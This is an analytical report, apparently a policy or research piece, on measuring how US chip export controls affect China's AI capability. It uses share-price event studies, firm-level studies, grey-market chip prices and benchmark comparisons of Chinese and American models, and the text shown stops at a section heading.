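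These raw movements can be roughly adjusted for the movement of the whole market. AktienCheck's *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, reports that Hong Kong's Hang Seng index had fallen 0.8% by midday. If each share normally moves in line with the index, the abnormal returns were about −4.2% for Alibaba, −2.2% for Tencent and +7.8% for SMIC. A proper study would estimate how much each share usually moves when the market does, which can change the results a lot. For example, Nvidia had fallen 4.12% the day before, when the Nasdaq-100 index lost just over 2.5%. If Nvidia usually moves about 1.6 times as far as that index, its abnormal return was close to zero.

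The relative sizes of the share price moves make sense because Chinese tenants matter a great deal to Malaysian data centres, while Alibaba also has a huge shopping business that doesn't depend on rented chips. SMIC's rise suggests that investors expected Chinese buyers to turn to domestic chips. However, SMIC could earn more by charging higher prices for the same number of chips, so its share price is poor evidence of how many chips China will be able to produce.

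Other news makes the causes harder to separate. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier over a scandal involving Megaspeed, and investors in South-East Asian data centres were already expecting more scrutiny. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet two days later. Alibaba launched its Qwen4-Max model the same week, according to CNA, and published its quarterly results on 19 November. A 20-day window like the one in the New York study would include the results, while a one-day window could miss trades by investors who took longer to understand a complicated rule.

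Expectations cause a different problem, because share prices respond only to the part of the news that investors hadn't foreseen. Suppose investors already see a 70% chance of a rule that would reduce a company's value by 10%. The price will have fallen 7% before the announcement, so the announcement lowers it by only about 3% more. An event study would measure less than a third of the damage.

### Nvidia's fall on 27 January 2025

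Share price reactions to news about Chinese AI are hard to interpret. In the most famous case, Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, losing almost $600 billion of market value, after DeepSeek's R1 model had come close to the best American models. Many commentators took the fall as proof that the export controls had failed.

The timing is odd for a reaction to new information, because DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and had disclosed in December how little compute it used to train the underlying V3 model. Investors seem to have reacted when the story spread widely, so an event study based on the release date would have missed most of the fall. Adjusting for the market's movement is also difficult, because Nvidia is such a large part of the Nasdaq that its own fall contributed to the index's drop of about 3% that day.

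Even a precise abnormal return would measure the change in Nvidia's expected profits, not the effect of export controls on China's AI capability. Investors may have feared that more efficient training would reduce demand for chips everywhere, including in the United States. That fear wouldn't show whether DeepSeek would have done better with more chips, and its founder had said six months earlier that the chip embargo was the lab's main problem. Nvidia's shares recovered the whole loss within six months as spending on data centres kept growing, so any fear about chip demand was short-lived.

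### Comparing blacklisted firms with similar ones

Company accounts and patent records allow a more direct look at Chinese firms. The usual method is difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the affected firms − change in similar unaffected firms

If the revenue of blacklisted firms (those on the Entity List) falls from 100 to 80 while that of similar firms rises from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is −30, which combines the fall of 20 with the missed growth of 10. The estimate is right only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the blacklisting. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two groups' revenues grew at similar rates beforehand.

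Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used data from 2012 to 2024 and found that, on average, blacklisting reduced a firm's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its total assets by 36%. Revenue was down 35% after one year and 82% after five, although the five-year figure covers only firms blacklisted before 2020. Electronics and computer firms were among the hardest hit, and their revenue fell sooner than that of other firms. They found no significant effect on profits or on the solvency ratio, a measure of financial health.

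Those results come from only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, because the rest lacked enough financial data. To be included, a firm needed at least three years of accounts after its blacklisting, which excludes firms that closed quickly. Their exclusion makes the average effect look smaller, and makes it less surprising that the study found no effect on solvency. The results could also overstate the effect, because Albertson and colleagues couldn't see whether firms had moved business to new companies that weren't on the list. A firm that did so would report a collapse in revenue even if its engineers were still making the same products at the new company.

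The firms in the sample were also fairly small, with an average of about 640 employees before blacklisting. The results may therefore not generalize well to Huawei, which matters far more to Chinese AI than most blacklisted firms do.

### Why studies of innovation disagree

Studies of patents and research spending reach opposite conclusions. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues at the World Bank found in *Technological Decoupling?* (2024) that blacklisting reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14% after adjusting for quality. They measured quality by how often later patents cited each one in its first three years. Zhang, Lee and Lou found in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (2025) that blacklisting increased both patent applications and research spending in a sample of companies traded on China's mainland stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022.

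Both results could be right, because they cover different firms. Cao and colleagues found that the fall came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed more patents after blacklisting, so a sample with many of them could show an overall increase. The most innovative firms also suffered less, which may be the more relevant finding for AI, where a few strong companies do most of the important work.

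The most convincing evidence that controls stimulate research comes from a 2007 rule that restricted US exports to China of goods with possible military uses. A draft of the rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. This is a better comparison group than most studies have, because the US government had considered restricting both sets of products.

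The affected firms increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their applications for patents related to the restricted goods. The comparison is imperfect because BIS dropped products partly because they had less military relevance, and China's government may have given more support to firms in the more sensitive fields.

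The firms did more research but may still have been worse off. Their imports of the restricted products from all countries fell by 55.4% of the earlier average, so they hadn't simply switched to other foreign suppliers. A company that spends five years developing a part it used to buy will report higher research spending and more patents, but it may have lost five years of progress elsewhere. The study is good evidence that a country under export controls keeps developing technology. It doesn't show whether controls will help China's chip industry catch up sooner, because making an advanced AI chip is much harder than replacing most of the goods on the 2007 list.

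Patent counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to Chinese ability. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American applications to China's patent office fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields, compared with other fields. Chinese firms may learn less from American inventions as a result, but the figure measures only American decisions to file in China.

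*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes an event study that covers the chip rules themselves, using data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It counts how often people copied software projects around four policy dates, including the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023. Its method of identifying Chinese activity is weak, because it assigns everything up to hour 17 of the day to China and everything later to the United States. If those hours are in universal time, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and a New York morning. Other events also make the results hard to interpret, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule and set off a rush of interest in AI software everywhere.

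### What scarcity prices can show

Grey-market prices are a closer measure of China's actual chip shortage because they show what buyers will pay for one more chip. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025 includes resale prices for three large deals.

| Chips | Manufacturer's price | Resale price | Mark-up | Resale price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | $50 million | $103 million | 106% | $51,500 |
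| 2,400 | – | $120 million | – | $50,000 |
| 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | 28% | $47,900 |

The resale prices per chip are close, but the two known mark-ups are very different. Most of that difference comes from the manufacturer's price, which works out to $25,000 a chip in one deal and $37,500 in the other. The second figure may include more of the surrounding server, so analysts should check what the original price covered before quoting a premium. The sample is also very small, consisting of three deals that happened to reach reporters.

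A premium over the normal price shows that the controls are making chips scarcer or more expensive to obtain. At double the normal price, a lab with a fixed budget gets half as many chips. But part of the premium compensates brokers for their work and legal risk, and buyers may demand a discount because Nvidia won't service the chips. The premium also doesn't measure the size of the shortage. A high premium could mean that thousands of companies are short of compute, or that a few rich ones are willing to pay a lot for a small number of chips. A falling premium might mean that smugglers have become more efficient, that Huawei's chips have improved or that demand has weakened.

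Prices just after an announcement are especially unreliable. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that some Chinese online shops were asking $5,500 to $6,900 for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card in late 2023, triple Nvidia's price, after the October rule led the company to limit sales. Sellers set those prices during a panic, and some may have found no buyers. CSIS dismissed the high prices as a consumer problem with no strategic importance, but that looks less certain now that Chinese companies have bought gaming and workstation cards in bulk for AI.

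Low rental prices for older chips can suggest that there is no shortage, even when large clusters of new chips are severely scarce. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while similar American companies charged about $10. Smuggled chips, lower running costs or weak demand could each explain the difference. The A100 was already four years old, and a lab can't train a leading model on a few scattered servers. There may be no public price for large clusters of new chips.

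Analysts would learn more from changes in the gap between Chinese and foreign rents than from a single comparison. If the November 2026 rule works, rents for Nvidia chips should rise inside China, while data centres in Malaysia that lose Chinese tenants may have to charge less. Charu Chanana of the investment bank Saxo told Reuters that overseas operators could face lower use and pressure on prices. To test this, analysts would need rents for the same chip, cluster size and contract length in both countries, before and after the rule.

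### Why firm results don't add up to a national effect

Multiplying the average estimated loss per blacklisted firm by the number of such firms can overstate China's total loss. Difference-in-differences compares the change in blacklisted firms with the change in other firms, and the other firms may have gained what the blacklisted ones lost. Suppose two Chinese firms each have revenue of 100. One goes on the Entity List and its revenue falls to 50, while the other takes most of the lost business and grows to 140. The method gives an effect of −90, but the two firms' combined revenue has fallen by only 10.

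Comparing blacklisted firms with other Chinese firms can also understate the damage if the controls hurt the other firms too. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected American suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that weren't on the lists, probably for fear that these customers would pass goods on. Cao and colleagues found a modest fall in patents among other Chinese firms in the same fields as blacklisted ones. The chip rules are even harder to study this way because they apply to the whole country, so there are no unaffected Chinese firms to compare.

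An average across firms also gives a small maker of electronic parts as much weight as a leading AI lab. A hundred such manufacturers could lose revenue with little effect on China's best models, but China could fall well behind if two or three labs couldn't get enough chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't publicly traded, so share prices can't show whether a chip shortage has hurt them.

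## Comparing the capabilities of Chinese and American models

Anyone can test the models that Chinese labs release, but three of the best-known comparisons with American models seem to disagree. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's HAI institute, gives a gap of 2.7% in March 2026 and concludes that the gap has "effectively closed".

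Much of the disagreement over the gap between Chinese and American models comes from using different units. Epoch AI and CAISI measure the gap in months, while Stanford measures it in rating points. Stanford's figure is equivalent to roughly five months.

### One scale for many tests

A benchmark is a set of tasks on which developers score models. No single benchmark stays useful for long. Tests from 2023 are now too easy for the best models, which get nearly everything right, and current tests are so hard that models from 2023 would have failed almost every task. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore call it a mistake to measure every model with one fixed set of tasks.

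The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model one number for ability and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise with ability. In its basic form, the relationship is:

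expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test still get comparable ability estimates, as long as scores from enough other models link the tests.

To turn scores into a lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last date when the leading American model was no better. It counts scores within one point of each other as equal. Repeating this for every day since 2023 gives an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

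The maximum lag of 14 months is weaker evidence about China's capability than it seems. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. The measured lag kept growing because no Chinese model had yet passed GPT-4, but for most of those 14 months no other American model had passed it either.

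The one-point rule can also change the result a lot. In the data behind the seven-month average, the best Chinese model on 1 December 2025 scored 145.3, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8. The difference is more than a point, so the lag that day was seven and a half months. Epoch AI later recalculated the index with more results. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December, then scored 146.5 and o3 scored 147.3, less than a point apart, so they counted as equal. The next American record after o3 came in June 2025, so the recalculated lag on 1 December was under six months.

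### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI uses a simpler version of the same theory, with no slope:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The evaluation used 16 benchmarks to estimate the abilities of 35 models, on a scale where every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 gives GPT-5.5 more than 12 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

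On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, however, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's results show how both findings can be true. The table gives CAISI's average scores separately for three benchmarks that DeepSeek left out of its report and for the other six that CAISI ran.

| Benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
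| Six others (science, mathematics, fixing software bugs) | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| Three that DeepSeek left out | 41% | 56% | 76% |

V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on the six benchmarks but is 15 points behind on the other three. Developers can't easily train on the tasks in two of those three: PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles. The third is a set of hacking challenges.

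DeepSeek may have tuned V4 Pro to well-known public tests, which would raise its scores on the six tests without making it equally good at unfamiliar tasks. The six tests may also be too easy. All three models score above 90% on every mathematics test, so there is little room for those scores to differ. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the average scores can't show how much each contributes.

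CAISI's weights are open to challenge too. It gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each for V4 Pro, so each of those benchmarks counted for a fifth of the total, while each of three mathematics competitions counted for a fifteenth. The three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst made up half the weight. In plain averages, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 14 percentage points if all nine benchmarks count equally and by 20 if all five fields do. CAISI's statistical model doesn't use plain averages, but the weights widen the gap there too. V4 Pro's hacking score is also partly an estimate, based on a subset of the tasks.

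There is no neutral way to weight different capabilities. Someone worried about cyberattacks would give hacking much more weight than a company choosing a model for office work would.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, which writes the export controls, so CAISI's choices deserve close scrutiny. It isn't obvious which result the department would prefer, because a long lag suggests that the controls work and a short one supports the case for tightening them. In response to suspicions of cherry-picking, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on one science test to rule out a faulty set-up.

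An evaluator that commits in advance can still choose fields where Chinese models are known to be weak. Before evaluating DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI had found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking slightly ahead of GPT-5 on a mathematics competition (93% to 92%) but far behind on a hacking benchmark (40% to 74%). But hacking was already one of CAISI's fields when it evaluated Kimi, so it didn't add the field to make V4 Pro look bad. CAISI has also published findings that favour DeepSeek. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged on both cost and performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

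Chinese models had a somewhat shorter lag on ECI in the same month. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. The first American model to score clearly higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the American frontier.

### What 2.7% means

Stanford took its figure from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The ratings work like those in chess:

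chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

In March 2026, the top American model, Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford divided the 39-point difference by 1,464 to get 2.7%. Under the rating formula, a model with a 39-point lead would be expected to win about 56% of comparisons.

The percentage gap is close to meaningless because the rating scale, like Celsius, has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the two models would have 503 and 464 and the gap would be 8.4%, but Opus would still win 56% of the time.

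A rough conversion to months is more useful. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is about five months of American progress. The conversion isn't exact, partly because Arena recalculates its ratings as votes come in, but it puts the gap that Stanford called "closed" within the range that Epoch AI found. The models were briefly near parity in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1, a gap at which o1 would win just under 51% of comparisons.

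Arena also measures what voters like. Two competent answers to an easy question can be hard to tell apart, even if one of the models would do much better on a hard question. Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford, argue that developers can test several variants of a model on the platform and learn to suit its voters. A high rating may partly reflect this tuning.

A percentage gap between test scores can mislead, even though the scores have a real zero. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year. A model that scores 90 out of 100 is only about 5% behind one that scores 95, but it makes twice as many mistakes. The same two models would be much further apart on a harder test.

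### How many months behind was Kimi K3?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It ranked above the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's ranking for building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held.

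The estimated lag between Chinese and American models depends heavily on how analysts define it. A backward-looking lag is the time since the best American models first reached the Chinese model's present ability. A forward-looking lag is the time Chinese labs will take to reach the present American level, which requires a forecast. Since two models seldom have the same score, analysts must also decide whether to compare a Chinese model with the American models that have the closest scores or to draw a trend line through each country's models and measure the distance between the lines in months.

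scaling01 calculated most of these for Kimi K3, using ECI and the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Index | Definition | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Distance between trends | 2.9 |
| ECI | Nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI | Distance between trends | 6.1 |
| ECI | Forecast time to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 (8.7–14.4) |

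Excluding the forecast, changing the index affects the result more than changing the definition. scaling01 prefers ECI because Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand and gives 58% of the total weight to coding and agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). That preference seems fair for a question about general ability, although a software company might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index.

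Trend lines smooth out the effect of arbitrary release dates, but they also hide real changes in the pace of progress. If Chinese progress sped up with Kimi K3, a line through all the earlier models would understate the new pace. The 11-month forecast also measures the lag forward from Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large step for American models, and this makes the lag look long.

scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's figures from the spring, the low end matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the high end matches GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The lag could therefore have been anywhere from three to seven months, even if analysts agreed on how to define it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and thought it was at least four.

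CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills within a week. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks on exploiting browser flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20. These differences are large, but they cover only one field, so they don't refute what Fedasiuk said about frontier AI in general. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results include capabilities that ordinary customers may not be able to use.

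Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet people kept describing China as catching up or even winning. China can be behind and still be catching up, but Kimi K3 had not caught up on any broad measure in the table.

### Eight points and four months

Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models shows that a single set of scores can produce different estimates of the lag. Open models are those whose weights anyone can download. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is a reasonable proxy for the gap between Chinese and American models.

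From January to May 2026, the best open model was on average eight ECI points and four months behind the best closed one. But Epoch AI also found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points would take almost seven months:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that one model has matched another. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats the open model as having plausibly caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous, since the open model may be weaker in the other 95%. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. The remaining month could easily come from uneven progress, because the frontier moves in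 jumps and the figure of 14 points a year is an average.

Both rules are valid. Four months is how recent a closed model could be without being demonstrably better than the open model, while six months is how long ago closed models were probably last at the open model's level. Newspapers usually report either figure as the number of months that open models are behind.

### The autumn of 2026

Chinese models seemed to fall back sharply in the autumn, as their gap with American models on the Artificial Analysis index grew from three points to 18. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored 60, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, Ahmed reports.

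More than half of the growth in the gap between the best open model and the leader came from a new version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, introduced at the end of October. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) describes the change. Tests that are private or have hidden answers now make up 60% of the index's weight. The new version widened the gap from three points to 12, and Fable 5.2 added about six more in November. GLM-5.3's score fell from 60 to 32, although the model itself had not changed.

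The drop fits the idea that Chinese labs tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI makes the same point about open models in general and warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. However, the new index also has harder tasks and puts more weight on long practical work. In one of its coding tests, a software project's maintainers decide whether they would accept the model's changes. A model could do worse on that test even if it had never been trained for the older ones. To isolate the effect of tuning, Artificial Analysis would have to compare models' scores on old and new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

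The gap also varied a lot between tests. On a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On a test of tasks done through a computer's command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, at 67%.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3% in early October, "the lowest on record". The new Artificial Analysis figures, released less than three weeks later, put it at about 21%, with 46 points for China and 58 for the US. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened.

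Several estimates give the gap in months for hacking alone. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports that the British institute found open models four months behind on short tasks and seven months behind on simulated networks in July, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of ECI that covers only cyber security. Ahmed's article presented this as a gap in intelligence, without mentioning that it applied only to cyber security.

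### Distillation

Some of the measured ability of Chinese models comes from American ones. A lab that trains on another model's answers can skip part of the trial and error behind them. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber security agency CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Anthropic has also repeatedly reported tracing such attempts to Chinese labs. Anthropic competes with those labs, but it is one of the few organisations that can see the queries used in these attempts.

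A distilled model's scores reflect real abilities, but a small lag behind American models is weaker evidence of China's own capacity when distillation helped achieve it. A lab that learns mostly from American models can follow them closely without being able to overtake them, and it might fall further behind if they became harder to copy. Distillation may also transfer skills that appear in ordinary answers better than rarer ones. The Decoder suggested it as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak hacking results.

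Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese labs' progress. scaling01 looked for an unnatural acceleration in that progress and found that, since some time between August and October 2025, the leading Chinese labs had been improving faster on the Artificial Analysis index than the American ones, despite having less compute. Distillation could cause that, but so could tuning models to the index, or following being easier than leading. scaling01 also picked the two fastest Chinese labs, which makes Chinese progress look faster than it was. Nathan Lambert, who has written about distillation at length, says in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that he doesn't consider it the major factor in how Chinese labs keep up.

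A better test would compare Chinese models before and after American labs tightened their safeguards. But Anthropic described its stronger defences in October 2026, only weeks before BIS restricted rented computing power, so a slowdown in 2027 would have at least two possible causes.

### Unreleased models, release dates and cost

Public comparisons leave out models that labs have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch on 7 April. scaling01 thinks that American labs also test for safety more thoroughly before releasing a model, which could add another month to China's true lag. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but probably for less time. Release dates are suitable for comparing what customers can use, but the date when a model finished training would be a better measure of what a country's labs can do.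 Labs seldom publish that date.

The measured lag fluctuates with release schedules. It grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, then drops at once. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, although the model had not changed. An analyst can therefore find either a shrinking or a growing lag by choosing the start and end dates. If the delays that insiders reported for GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 are real, the lag will rise in early 2027 before anyone knows how good those models are.

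Accounting for cost can reverse a ranking. On the new Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5's score varies by 23 points between its lowest and highest computation settings, while its cost rises from $0.98 to $10.04 a task. If its score of 58 is for the highest setting, it scores about 35 at the lowest, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46. In August, GLM-5.3 came within three points of Claude Opus 5 at $0.68 a task, compared with $2.34 for Opus. A comparison at equal cost would therefore put Chinese models closer to American ones than the usual comparison at the highest settings.

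A model's price can be a poor guide to the compute it uses, because an American lab may charge a large margin and a Chinese lab may sell at a loss to win customers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 believes that it needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer. For a country that is short of chips, the number of answers each chip can produce matters more than the price of an answer. Calculating that number requires knowing the hardware, the number of active parameters and the number of tokens per task, and American labs publish hardly any of this information.

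## Measuring use in the economy and the armed forces

China's best model shows what its leading lab can build, but not how many people can use it or what companies and the armed forces do with it. Brookings argues that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to artificial general intelligence mattered, but that China is taking a different approach. National AI capability can mean at least four things, and each depends on chips in a different way.

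| Capability | What it requires | Shortage that would hurt most |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Fast chips with fast links, in one cluster for one lab | Large clusters of advanced chips |
| Volume of inference | Many chips with fast memory, which can be in different places | Total number of chips, and HBM |
| Adoption by firms | Affordable access to somebody's model | Inference capacity, once providers raise prices or ration access |
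| Military use | Anything from one server to a supercomputer | Depends on the task; a few chips are often enough |

A single rule can affect training and inference very differently. The April 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip mainly threatened inference, while the November 2026 rule on rented computing power mainly threatens large training runs.

### One big cluster or a big national total

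CSIS considers concentrated compute more important than the national total. It compares the contest to nuclear deterrence, where a country doesn't need parity. It thought China could pool its chips for one lab and possibly keep up as the largest American clusters grew from about 100,000 chips to between 300,000 and 500,000. CSIS expects this strategy to fail in the long run because a lab can't assemble millions of chips for a single model from smuggled, downgraded and domestic supplies.

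RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a country short of total compute can train a competitive model but will have fewer leading labs, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. It compares such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still build a flagship product but can't make many units or try out many new products. RAND thinks of AI systems as "virtual employees" and expects the United States, with about ten times China's compute, to be able to deploy proportionally more of them.

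Data on how AI companies spend their compute can help analysts weigh these arguments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models at three companies. It was about 10% at OpenAI and, among Chinese companies, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

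Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, split about evenly between research and inference. If a tenth of the research half went to final training runs, those runs would have occupied an average of about 87,000 H100e, or 3% of ChinaTalk's April 2026 total for China, which includes rented chips. OpenAI's total use equals 61% of China's total. China therefore has enough chips for a leading training run, as CSIS says, but a lab with only enough chips for the final run couldn't do the experiments needed to decide what to train.

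The 87,000 figure is rough because it applies a share from 2024 to the compute of 2025, and that share measures spending rather than calculations performed. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for more than a tenth of the calculations.

A lab that follows others may also need fewer experiments, because it can learn from what has already worked. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. Z.ai doesn't fit that expectation. MiniMax does, but its share drops to 12% without its video models, whose training compute is very uncertain. Three companies are too few to settle the question. It matters a lot for the dispute because, if followers can skip most of the experiments, one large cluster may be enough to stay close to the American companies, while overtaking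 them would take far more compute.

Analysts also shouldn't treat the ratio of national compute totals as the ratio between leading labs. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. A government that directed most of its country's chips to one lab could make up some of the national gap. CSIS suggests that China could hide such a concentration of chips in an industrial site that already uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter.

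Concentrating computing power is also harder with Chinese chips than with Nvidia's. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. That is almost exactly the ratio of the chips' peak speeds, so the estimate doesn't account for Huawei's weaker software or the difficulty of getting three times as many chips to work together.

### Inference and the firms that use it

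The evidence on deployment is mixed. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the historian Chris Miller concluded that the chip controls hadn't seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models but might have made it harder to offer them at scale. DeepSeek had to restrict developers' access to its models after releasing R1, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. A senior executive at Tencent's cloud business suggested that chip shortages could slow adoption or raise its cost.

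However, Miller also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused. Both can be true if the idle chips are in badly run data centres that can't serve models reliably. Miller suggests that the controls may have contributed to the waste by making state-owned firms think that buying AI chips was politically important, though he calls the evidence for this weak. If he is right, the controls raised China's chip count without adding much useful compute.

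Chip export controls seem to have had little effect so far on companies that build AI into their products, but the evidence is thin. Jia Zijian, a founder, said in The Straits Times that the effect on these companies had been minimal, but this was one person's impression from the weeks around the November 2026 rule. Firms that use other companies' models would feel a chip shortage only after their suppliers raised prices, limited access or fell behind with new releases. Many rented clusters were also still within their grace period when Jia spoke.

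To measure the effect on adoption, analysts could track what Chinese providers charge for a given quality of answer, how often they turn customers away and how many firms use AI in their daily work. They would have to compare these trends with those in other countries, because adoption also depends on software, skills and demand. Miller points out that specialised commercial tools may need less compute than general-purpose models. If such tools produce most of AI's economic value, the controls could harm China's economy less than they harm its labs.

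### Market share abroad

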